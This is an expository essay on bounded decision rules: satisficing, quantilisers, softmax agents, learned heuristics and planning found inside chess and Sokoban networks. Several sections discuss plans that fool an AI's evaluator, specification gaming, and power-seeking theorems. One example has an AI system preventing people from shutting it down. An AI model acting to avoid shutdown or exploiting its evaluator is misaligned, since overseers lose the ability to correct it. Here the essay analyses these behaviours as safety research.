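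Orseau and Ring suggest picturing a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in John Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and its utility is 1 for every step on which the heart survives. Patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. The world can rewrite the agent or kill it. The world also determines how fast the agent thinks, so the theory needs no separate time limit.

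We no longer have to solve the puzzles about self-reference first, because the best block is the one whose heart survives longest on average, whether or not it contains a model of itself. But finding that block means comparing all the possible ones, and a square of 20 by 20 cells has about 10^120 starting patterns. As with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the designer does the maximising instead of the agent, and would need to know ρ as well. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ for our own universe. They also observe that programmers are part of the world, so the designer is another embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

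## What happens if an agent stops short of the maximum?

A designer who does the maximising for an agent still has to find the best of an enormous number of candidates. The agent could instead settle for a plan that is good enough. What it does then depends on how it chooses among such plans.

### The first acceptable offer

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and she must answer each before seeing the next. She takes the first offer of $15,000 or more. That threshold is her *aspiration level*, and Simon later named her rule *satisficing*.

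Simon replies that the seller never has the $16,000 and $25,000 offers in front of her at once, when others object that a rational seller should care about the difference. If she turns down $16,000, she is gambling on what comes next.

The seller could try to set the aspiration level perfectly. Simon shows that the best acceptance price on any day equals what she can expect to get if she refuses and follows the best policy from then on. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and has to sell by the third day. On the last day she has to take the offer she gets, which averages $15,000. On the second day she should therefore accept anything above $15,000. If she reaches the second day, she will then average $16,250, so on the first day she should refuse anything below that. This policy earns $16,953 on average. A roughly right aspiration level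 does almost as well. A seller who uses $15,000 on both of the first two days averages $16,875, only $78 less, while one who holds out for $18,000 on those days averages $16,440.

To calculate the best minimum price to accept, a seller needs to know the odds of every offer on every remaining day. Simon thinks people rarely know these odds. His seller starts with a high minimum and adjusts it as offers come in. More generally, Simon expects aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A more persistent agent may keep its standards and search more widely. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could calculate. They were very reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options.

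Satisficing also saves a lot of work. As Ortega and colleagues point out, an agent can tell whether a plan is good enough by looking at that plan alone, but it has to know about all the others to tell whether the plan is the best. Simon tested this on two chess positions. There are about 10^24 legal variations over sixteen moves (eight for each player), but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he was searching for a clearly won position instead of the best move. Satisficing also doesn't need a single scale of value. Someone choosing a job can insist on a minimum salary and a bearable climate without deciding how many dollars a sunny day is worth.

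Simon admits that he has no theory of the order in which people examine their options, although the order determines which acceptable option they take. Some later theorists avoid the problem by defining a satisficer as an agent that picks at random from all the options above the threshold, but this is a different rule. If 100 plans for raising money are good enough and 90 of them involve fraud, the random picker commits fraud nine times in ten, while a person who tends to think of honest plans first will hardly ever commit fraud, because she stops searching before she reaches the fraudulent plans.

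Neither rule protects an agent from errors in its evaluator. If the aspiration level is higher than any sound plan can reach, only plans that the evaluator overrates will pass, and a persistent agent will keep searching until it finds one.

### The top tenth

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* limits this danger by fixing the share of plans that count as good enough instead of the score they must reach. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises the idea. The agent starts with a base distribution over plans, such as the probability that a person would carry out each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and draws one plan from that fraction. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it approaches argmax over the plans that the base distribution allows.

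Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of plan *a* and *Q*(*a*) the quantiliser's. Discarding the lower-ranked plans leaves a fraction *q* of the probability, so the agent scales up what remains by 1/*q*, and no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

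The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which plans cause it.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top-rated one is a disaster, worth 1,000 less than its rating, and all the other ratings are correct. Argmax always picks the disaster. A 10 per cent quantiliser picks one of the top 100 plans at random, so it picks the disaster 1 per cent of the time.

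| Rule | Average rating | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 50% quantiliser | 75 | 0.2% | 73 |
| 10% quantiliser | 95 | 1% | 85 |
| 1% quantiliser | 99.5 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Argmax | 100 | 100% | −900 |

The best fraction here is about 14 per cent, but a designer could work that out only by knowing how bad the disaster is and how likely the base distribution is to produce it.

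Other cautious rules can offer the same protection, but none achieves a higher average rating. If a designer wants no hidden harm, whatever it is, to rise more than tenfold, then no plan can have more than ten times its base probability, because all the harm might come from that plan. Within this limit, a 10 per cent quantiliser gets the highest average rating by giving the top-rated plans ten times their base probability until the total reaches one. *When to use quantilization* describes a frontier, in which quantilisers with different values of *q* give the best available trade-offs between the average rating and the guarantee.

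An agent can also use best-of-*N* selection, which means drawing *N* plans and taking the highest-rated one. With ten draws, it can't make any plan more than ten times as likely either, and it picks the disaster about 1 per cent of the time. But its average rating is 91, compared with the quantiliser's 95. *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilisers, recommends best-of-*N* as a simpler method that is almost as good.

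A satisficer that draws its plans at random from the base distribution is also a quantiliser, with *q* equal to the share of the distribution that meets its threshold. If only the disaster meets the threshold, *q* is one in a thousand, and the satisficer chooses the same plan as argmax. Another worry, raised by MIRI, is that a satisficer might reach its threshold by building a maximiser. A quantiliser is much less likely to do this if such plans are very rare in the base distribution.

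### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be bad. Suppose that half the base distribution's plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden loss of 1,000. These cancel out on average across the base distribution, but if the harmful plans have the higher scores, a 50 per cent quantiliser picks only harmful plans. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which rule has the best guarantee in each case, assuming that the base distribution's average hidden loss is limited. Quantilising has the best guarantee if a plan's hidden benefit is limited. If a plan's hidden loss is limited but its hidden benefit isn't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base distribution or maximising outright. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

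Carey also tested the idea on three computer games, using recordings of human players as the base distribution and a misleading score. In one game, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was scored for leaning forwards, and a system trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximising system in all three games. A 1 per cent quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an exact quantiliser, because Carey's were neural networks trained on limited data. The top tenth of his 380 pinball recordings is only 38 games, and learning from so few examples may hurt performance more than their higher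 quality helps it.

A designer also has to find a base distribution. *Explained simply* suggests using a trained model that the designer already believes to be safe, which leaves most of the problem to whoever trains that model. If the model imitates people, the agent will also have trouble finding plans that people would be very unlikely to think of. Suppose that one in a billion of the plans a person might produce would cure a certain disease. To find the cure reliably, the agent needs *q* to be around one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows hidden harm to rise a billionfold. A uniform distribution over all possible sequences of actions would include the cure, but also every plan that fools the evaluator, and such plans might fill the top tenth.

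Repeated choices can undo the protection too. Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, the base distribution gives each answer a 50 per cent chance, and the agent applies a 50 per cent quantiliser to each decision separately. It takes the higher-rated answer every time, so it is certain to produce a sequence that the base distribution would produce about once in a million tries. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each answer, the expected total at most doubles. But if the harm comes from the whole sequence, for example because the 20 answers spell out a password, it can become about a million times as likely.

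The agent can restore the original limit by ranking whole policies and drawing one of them, but then it has to evaluate whole policies again. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead assumes that costs at different steps are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that can see which of a finite number of states it is in can quantilise in polynomial time, so quantilising is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

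### A price for leaving the base distribution

Ortega, Braun and their colleagues let the agent move as far from the base distribution as it likes, but charge it for the distance. The agent chooses a distribution *P* over plans to maximise

$$\sum_a P(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{D(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how much *P* differs from the base distribution *D*, and Ortega and colleagues treat it as the information the agent has to process to get from *D* to *P*. For example, if the agent settles on one plan out of 100 equally likely ones, the second sum is log 100, or about 4.6. The smaller the strength β, the more heavily the second sum counts against the expected utility, and the closer the agent stays to *D*.

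To find the best *P*, define a new distribution

$$P^{*}(a) = \frac{D(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b D(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log Z - \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{P^{*}(a)}\Big]$$

The remaining sum has the same form as the penalty. Such a sum is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is *P* = *P**. The agent multiplies each plan's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the plan's utility. When all the base probabilities are equal, this rule is called *softmax*.

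Suppose that three plans have base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and utilities of 0, 1 and 10, and that β is 0.5. Multiplying the base probabilities by the exponential factors, which are 1, 1.65 and 148.4, gives weights of 0.90, 0.148 and 1.484. Dividing the weights by their total, 2.533, gives probabilities of about 0.36, 0.06 and 0.59. This distribution scores 1.86 on the penalised objective, while the base distribution scores 0.19. Always taking the third plan scores 0.79, because the penalty subtracts 9.21 from its utility of 10.

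The agent can produce these probabilities without calculating them. It draws a plan from the base distribution, accepts it with probability *e*^(β(*U* − *U**)), and draws again if it rejects it. Here *U** is an aspiration level, usually the highest utility of any plan. With *U** at 10, the agent always accepts the third plan but accepts the other two only about 1 per cent of the time, and it needs 59 draws on average. This is satisficing with a soft threshold. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million plans whose utilities ran from 0 to 1, most of them low. If β is 10, then by the formula the agent should look at about 19 plans and end up with a utility of about 0.89 on average, against 0.33 for a random plan. A larger set of plans with the same spread of utilities, even a trillion, would take no more draws.

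Large errors in the scores are much more dangerous for softmax than for a quantiliser. If the 1,000 equally likely plans are scored from 0 to 10, except for the disaster, which is wrongly scored at 100, then with β at 0.5 the disaster gets more than 10^19 times as much weight as any other plan. The agent is virtually certain to choose it, because softmax is close to argmax whenever one plan's lead is large compared with 1/β. A quantiliser still picks the disaster only 1 per cent of the time, because it uses the ranking and ignores the size of the lead.

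An aspiration level can also cap the advantage of a high rating. If the agent draws and accepts plans as before, with *U** set at 10, it accepts any plan rated 10 or more with probability 1. The disaster's rating of 100 then gives it no advantage over a plan rated 10, and the agent picks it only about 0.5 per cent of the time. But this works only if the designer knows roughly how good a plan can really be.

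### Is this argmax in disguise?

The quantiliser and the penalised agent both still solve maximisation problems, but they choose among probability distributions over plans, while an all-plans maximiser compares single plans. Expected utility is an average of the plans' utilities and can't exceed the highest of them, so a maximiser of expected utility never gains by randomising. The same is true of any criterion that scores plans one at a time. The mixture of 0.36, 0.06 and 0.59 could tie for best only if the three plans had equal scores, and then every other mixture of them would tie too. So no criterion that scores single plans can explain why the agent uses those particular probabilities.

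As with bounded optimality, the agent does not have to compute the argmax itself. It can draw plans and accept or reject each one without comparing plans or distributions with one another.

A harder question for defenders of sampling is why an agent should ever take a plan other than the one it rates highest. One answer is that finding the top plan takes too long. The other is that the ratings may be wrong. But an agent that knew how the errors were distributed would not need to randomise, because it could correct for them, as Smith and Winkler do for the optimiser's curse, and then take the plan with the highest corrected rating.

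Randomising helps when the agent knows only that the base distribution is fairly safe on average. Suppose that the average hidden harm over 1,000 equally likely plans is 1 unit, and the agent doesn't know which plans are harmful. A single plan might account for all 1,000 units. An agent that settles on any one plan risks choosing that one, while an agent that spreads its choice evenly over 100 plans has an expected harm of at most 10 units. The second agent is still maximising the value it can guarantee in the worst case, but it does so by randomising over many plans, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the accuracy of one rating.

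### What satisficers share with maximisers

Stopping short of the maximum doesn't remove every tendency that worries people about maximisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man, who is killed by a ghost if he goes left but can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser goes left in only two of the six possible orders, those in which death is worth 10. In each of these, swapping death's value with a fruit's gives an order in which he survives.

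Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it in this way. They prove that if every setting that leads to outcome A can be matched with *n* different settings that lead to B, and no two settings for A share a match, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. The proof only counts settings, so it applies whether or not the agent maximises. An agent can usually reach more outcomes by staying alive than by dying, so most settings lead it to stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli regard keeping options open as a form of seeking power.

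Turner's announcement of the paper, also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, says that the results cover satisficers "as I formalized them", and that qualification is important. His satisficer picks at random from everything above the threshold. Simon's takes the first acceptable option it comes to. With a threshold of 3, they behave very differently:

| Rule | Chance that Pac-Man dies, averaged over the six orders |
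|---|---|
| Maximise | 1/3 |
| Pick at random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 1/3 |
| Take the first outcome worth at least 3, considering death first | 2/3 |
| Take the first outcome worth at least 3, considering death last | 0 |

Any rule that depends only on the utilities must give one third, because each of the three outcomes takes each rank equally often across the six orders. If 500 outcomes required staying alive, the figure would be 1 in 501. The result doesn't apply to Simon's rule, which also depends on the order of search, and that order can make the agent more or less likely to stay alive.

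A base distribution can have the same effect. The announcement covers quantilisers only if their base distribution is uniform. Suppose an AI system can allow people to shut it down or prevent this in one of two ways, with the three options again worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. With a uniform base distribution, a 10 per cent quantiliser allows shutdown in a third of the orders. If the base distribution gives 98 per cent to allowing shutdown and 1 per cent to each alternative, the quantiliser allows it 90 per cent of the time on average, and 80 per cent of the time even when its utility function ranks shutdown last.

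"Most" in these theorems counts every reshuffling of a utility function equally, although people don't choose an agent's goals that way. A reader of the announcement also pointed out that these comparisons can be circular: most settings may favour A over B, most B over C, and most C over A. Turner agreed and liked the reader's suggested fix.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that theorems of this kind don't show that an agent would seize power at other people's expense. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He is right that the counts don't show how far an agent would go. But only some of the many possible utility functions include caring about other people, and lowering a satisficer's threshold doesn't give it one of those.

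## How do learned habits and values choose actions without comparing all plans?

A quantiliser needs a base distribution, and Simon's satisficer needs an order in which plans come to mind. In people, animals and trained machines, both come from experience. Experience can also produce an action directly, so an agent may act well without a list of plans to choose from.

### Working out an answer or learning it

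Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of getting good answers. A *direct* optimiser searches for the answer when the case arises, as the angler did when she worked backwards from her second day. An *amortised* optimiser applies a mapping that it learned from earlier cases and their solutions, as the angler does when she follows the maxim "try the new place first, and go back if it was good". It is called amortised because the work of learning is spread over many uses.

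That cost can be large. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess program Stockfish score 15.3 billion moves by searching for 50 milliseconds on each, and then trained a neural network to predict the scores. The scoring alone took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so Stockfish would need about 1.5 seconds to choose a move this way. The network would have to choose about 510 million moves before it repaid the cost of its examples, even if running it cost nothing. (It doesn't cost nothing, and Ruoss and colleagues say their network is too slow for computer chess tournaments.)

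A direct optimiser has to compute each decision separately, and the computation required rises steeply with the horizon and the number of available actions. Millidge adds that chance, hidden information and continuous movements all make planning harder. But a direct optimiser needs very little experience. Given the rules of chess and enough computing power, it can play arbitrarily well, while an amortised player has to learn from millions of games.

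An amortised optimiser answers quickly, but its answers are only as good as its examples and its ability to generalise from them. More computing power doesn't remove this limit. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A model that had learned its training data perfectly would write what people today might write if they were imagining such a textbook, because the data contain no real ones.

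Millidge thinks this limit also makes amortised agents safer, since their behaviour should stay fairly close to what they learned from. A direct optimiser given more computing power can suddenly do something unlike anything it has done before. This reasoning is sound if the learned mapping doesn't contain a search of its own, but Millidge accepts that it might.

### Trying many options or acting once

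Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. A *selection* process produces many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one, so a bad candidate wastes only the time taken to check it. A *control* process acts in the real world and gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can correct its course as it flies but can't fly the route again. A thermostat, a simpler controller, turns on the heating when the room gets cold, without comparing heating schedules.

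A chess program is a controller that uses selection to choose its actions. It compares many moves in its model of the game, then plays one that it can't take back. The search can only be as good as the model, but whether the program wins depends on the actual game.

Hay and colleagues criticised Go programs for selecting among simulated moves with rules designed for control, where every bad try causes a real loss.

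Searching is also partly control, because the searcher can't get back the time each evaluation uses. It gets only one chance at each decision about what to examine next. A program could search for the best thing to examine next, but Demski notes that programmers usually avoid this unless each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. In most working programs, then, the regress of deliberating about deliberation ends with a rule that picks the next thing to examine without another search.

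Demski has no exact definition of "selection" or "control" and is still somewhat confused about the boundary between them. Evolution is a selection process because it tries out many organisms, but it tries them all in the actual world.

### How AlphaZero divides the work

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, combines search with learned judgement. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of the final result, called the value, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. AlphaZero chooses a move as follows:

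1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. It takes the network's value for that position instead of playing the game out to the end.
3. It adds this value to the running average for every move along the path.
4. It repeats these steps many times, then plays the move it has tried most often.

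A move is promising if the policy gives it a high probability, if it has led to good values so far, or if the search has rarely tried it. A typical rule for combining these is

$$Q + P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is its probability under the policy, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of tries for all moves in that position.

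Suppose the search is choosing between a quiet move, whose value averages 0.2 when tried, and a sacrifice, which counts as 0 until the search has tried it. If the policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent, the search tries the quiet move 46 times before it first tries the sacrifice. If the policy gives it 20 per cent, the search tries the quiet move only six times first. A good policy therefore saves a lot of work, but a bad one can long delay the search from trying the best move.

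AlphaZero gets its policy and value by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Here *v* is the value the network predicted and *z* is the actual result, while *p*ₐ is the probability the policy gave to move *a* and πₐ is that move's share of the tries in the search. The network thus learns to guess straight away what the search took a long time to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

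In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish with a minute for each move, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. These figures overstate how much computing AlphaZero saved, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more computation than using the handwritten formula Stockfish had at the time, and the two programs ran on different hardware. Stockfish has since adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, so it now also combines search with learned evaluation.

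### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues measured how well such programs play when they can't search. The table gives ratings from their tournament, which included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design. A player rated 400 points higher than its opponent should score about ten times as much over a series of games.

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | Both, with 400 simulations per move |
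|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With a search of 400 simulations, AlphaZero should score about 98 per cent against its own policy alone, so searching helps a great deal. But Leela's policy is still a strong player without search. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores played about as well as Leela's policy, with a rating of 2299. It reached grandmaster level, with a rating of 2895, in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

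This network plays without search, but it still scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It compares about 30 actions rather than whole plans. In tests with a smaller network, a version that output a move directly solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for the version that scored moves. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the amount of training data, since each position supplies only one best move but a score for every legal move.

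The searchless program also sometimes failed to win from overwhelming positions. In such a position, several moves may all get the highest possible score, and the program once chose a checkmate in five moves when it had one in three. Because it doesn't carry a plan over from one move to the next, it can keep switching between winning ideas, and it sometimes draws or even loses as a result. It has nothing like Bratman's intentions, which would keep it on one plan. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by using Stockfish to choose the move when the top five all looked winning.

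Learned judgement can also succeed where search struggles. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and the Leela team show a position in which only one move saves the game, by setting up a fortress that the stronger side can't break down. Their network finds the move and evaluates the position as a draw. A program that counts pieces some moves ahead may keep scoring the position as a large advantage for the stronger side, because the count doesn't change within the moves it searches.

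### Values that steer what comes to mind

Unlike a chess program, a person has many aims. Turner and Quintin Pope have proposed that human values are *shards*, influences on decisions that are active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who enjoys seeing a friend smile. The pleasure makes the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, more likely in similar situations.

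Turner describes a liking for sweets as thousands of small rules. One might be to reach for a sweet when you see it. Another might be to make getting sweets a goal when you are hungry and the plan you are considering would take you past a sweet shop. If you lost one of these rules, you would still like sweets. A single fault does much more harm in the evaluator of an agent that maximises over all plans. Turner says that "maximising" a liking for sweets makes no literal sense, since a collection of rules needn't produce any number to maximise.

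These influences also affect what a person thinks about next. Turner illustrates this with the son from his parable who cares about working hard. Before school, the boy's friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during mathematics. He wants to work hard, so he looks for a way to avoid this. He asks a friend about the homework and starts to walk away, without ever comparing all the ways he could spend the morning. Turner calls the story speculative, and it is best read as describing how such a mind could work.

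He also sketches a planning loop for an AI that values diamonds:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing, and predict how many diamonds it would lead to.
2. Ask a learned model to suggest five changes to the current plan.
3. Predict the result of each change in turn, and keep the first one that leads to more diamonds.
4. Repeat until the model can't find an improvement, then carry out the plan.

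Carrying out the plan may include a different kind of search, such as looking for better ways to make diamonds. The loop closely resembles Pollock's locally global planning, which also starts from nothing and keeps any change that helps. Turner adds an account of where the suggestions come from, and the first suggestion can greatly affect the final plan. Pollock's truck driver can arrive at a two-trip plan if the first suggestion is to take the gold alone, but she may get stuck with a single trip if it is to take both loads together.

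The loop also limits the harm from evaluation errors, because the agent considers few plans. Ten rounds of five suggestions make 50 plans. If the agent would greatly overrate one plan in 10,000, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of meeting such a plan. But if it meets one, it will probably accept it and then find nothing that looks better.

Turner expects a reflective agent to beat these odds because it can evaluate ways of searching as well as plans. If it predicts that rating every conceivable plan would turn up one that fools it, it has good reason, by its own standards, not to search that way. This protects it only from errors it can foresee. One of Turner's readers imagined the hard-working boy reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distraction. Turner agreed that the boy could make such a mistake, but said he wouldn't be looking for mistakes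 to make. Turner also allows that one value can lead an agent to misapply another, as when someone who wants an expensive laptop persuades himself that buying it will help the economy.

### Do brains choose plans by scoring them?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safe, replied to Turner that human brains more or less do choose plans by how an internal evaluator rates them. He doubted that anyone could feasibly build a human-level AI that worked differently, and he predicted that any alternative Turner proposed would turn out to be a case of the same method.

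Turner strongly disagrees. He says that someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating, but isn't aiming for a high rating. That would be his aim if all he wanted was to find the plan he would rate most fun. Turner also denies that a limited search is just a search of all plans with some ruled out. He holds that no part of the brain could correctly rule out every misleading plan if it were applied to all possible plans. A search for the plan that most strongly excited a person's values would probably end with something like twitching on the floor.

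Byrnes has a point about the planning loop, which gives each plan a number and keeps the higher one. Turner's reply is still good, because the loop doesn't look for the highest possible number. Both agree that people rate the plans they think of, so finding brain activity that tracks how good a plan seems would not settle their disagreement.

A more telling experiment would interfere with that activity. If all of a person's values act through one common score, then artificially raising that score should make her more likely to adopt whatever plan she is considering, whichever of her values is active. If her values are separate influences, disturbing one should change her choices only in situations where it normally operates. The result could also fall in between, with separate influences feeding into a common score, in which case both views would be partly right.

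Testing whether people avoid options that are likely to fool them would be less informative. Turner's account predicts that they will, but Byrnes could also explain this by saying that people rate ways of searching too.

### Habit and planning in people

Psychologists have a good way to tell habit from planning. Suppose the red boat takes the angler to the north island on 70 per cent of days and to the south island on the rest, while the blue boat does the reverse. One day she takes the red boat, ends up on the south island and catches many fish. If she acts from habit, she will take the red boat again, because she succeeded after taking it. If she plans, she will take the blue boat, because it is more likely to reach the south island. Over many days, someone who does both will tend to repeat successful choices, but less often when the success followed an unusual crossing.

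According to Millidge's summary of the research, people both plan and use learned responses. They rely almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar, when they aren't concentrating, or when they are doing several tasks at once. They can plan when a problem is new and they have the energy. People also seem to shift between the two as needed, whereas a program like AlphaZero always uses its learned judgements at the same points in its search. If this is right, Byrnes's description covers at most part of what people do, because someone acting from habit isn't rating plans.

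### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can interfere with a trained neural network much more precisely than with a brain. They can also check whether a network has learned to plan without being designed to. Millidge thought learning to plan would be difficult for networks with a fixed number of layers and no loops, since search usually takes repeated steps.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with loops. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can easily get a box stuck for good. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps, without being given a search procedure or an explicit model of the game.

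Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the player would next step onto it, and another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given only the board, and their predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predicted routes improved.

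The researchers then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it would represent the long one. Altering the last of the network's three layers made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials respectively, though the 27.8 per cent figure varied widely. So the routes the network represents help determine the player's moves.

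The network appears to build its plans gradually rather than list whole plans and score them. Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and changing when they ran into problems. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain groups of units store which way a box will move from each square, and the connections between them extend the route one square at a time. When a route fails, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. This is a search, but it builds and repairs a few partial plans, much as Turner's loop does.

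### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Leela's policy network has 15 layers and no loops, so it is a harder test of Millidge's expectation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. A probe of the network predicted with 92 per cent accuracy the move that Leela's side should play after the opponent's reply. Probes of an untrained copy were only 15 per cent accurate.

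Jenner and colleagues also showed that the network uses this information. When they disrupted the activity on the square where the later move would land, the effect was typically enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 per cent to 13. So a network with a fixed number of steps can look ahead. They didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which a search would require.

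The network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate, some earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of looking ahead, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

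Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play. To test whether this caused the mistakes, they altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Puzzles are a biased sample because they often reward a sacrifice, and caution is probably a good habit in ordinary games.

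This fits Turner's idea of competing influences better than the idea of a single score. Leela's network also estimates the value of positions, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles it gives a higher value to the position after the right move than to the position after the move its policy chooses. A usable score is available, but the policy doesn't follow it. One chess network can't show how brains work, and the full Leela program does use the score when it searches.

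With enough search, the program recovers the forgotten solutions. It has to search longer than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer, because the final layer gives the right move a low probability. In one forgotten checkmate, the right move had a probability of 5.8 per cent, close to that of the sacrifice that the search took 46 tries to reach. On puzzles that the policy already solves, the final layer makes the search more effective.

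## Can an agent learn whose advice to follow when it cannot work out the answer?

When parts of a mind disagree, as the layers of Leela's network do about a sacrifice, the part that prevails isn't always right. An agent that can't search far enough to find the answer can still keep track of which sources have given it good advice.

Suppose an agent can take either 60 cents or a bet that pays a dollar if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1. An agent that could choose the best of all possible plans would already know the digit. A real agent cannot compute it, and should presumably take the 60 cents, since a bet on an unpredictable digit is worth about 50 cents. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets out a standard of rational choice that supports this judgement. The standard does not assume unlimited computing power or a correct model of the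 world, but it applies only to agents that make many decisions and learn from them.

### Promises and tests

Each day the agent sees a finite list of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume there is a fact about this. The agent cares only about today's reward, however its choice affects later days.

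The agent also has a pool of advisers. An adviser is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent states its own estimate *e*ₜ of the reward *r*ₜ it will get on day *t*. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\;\leq\;0$$

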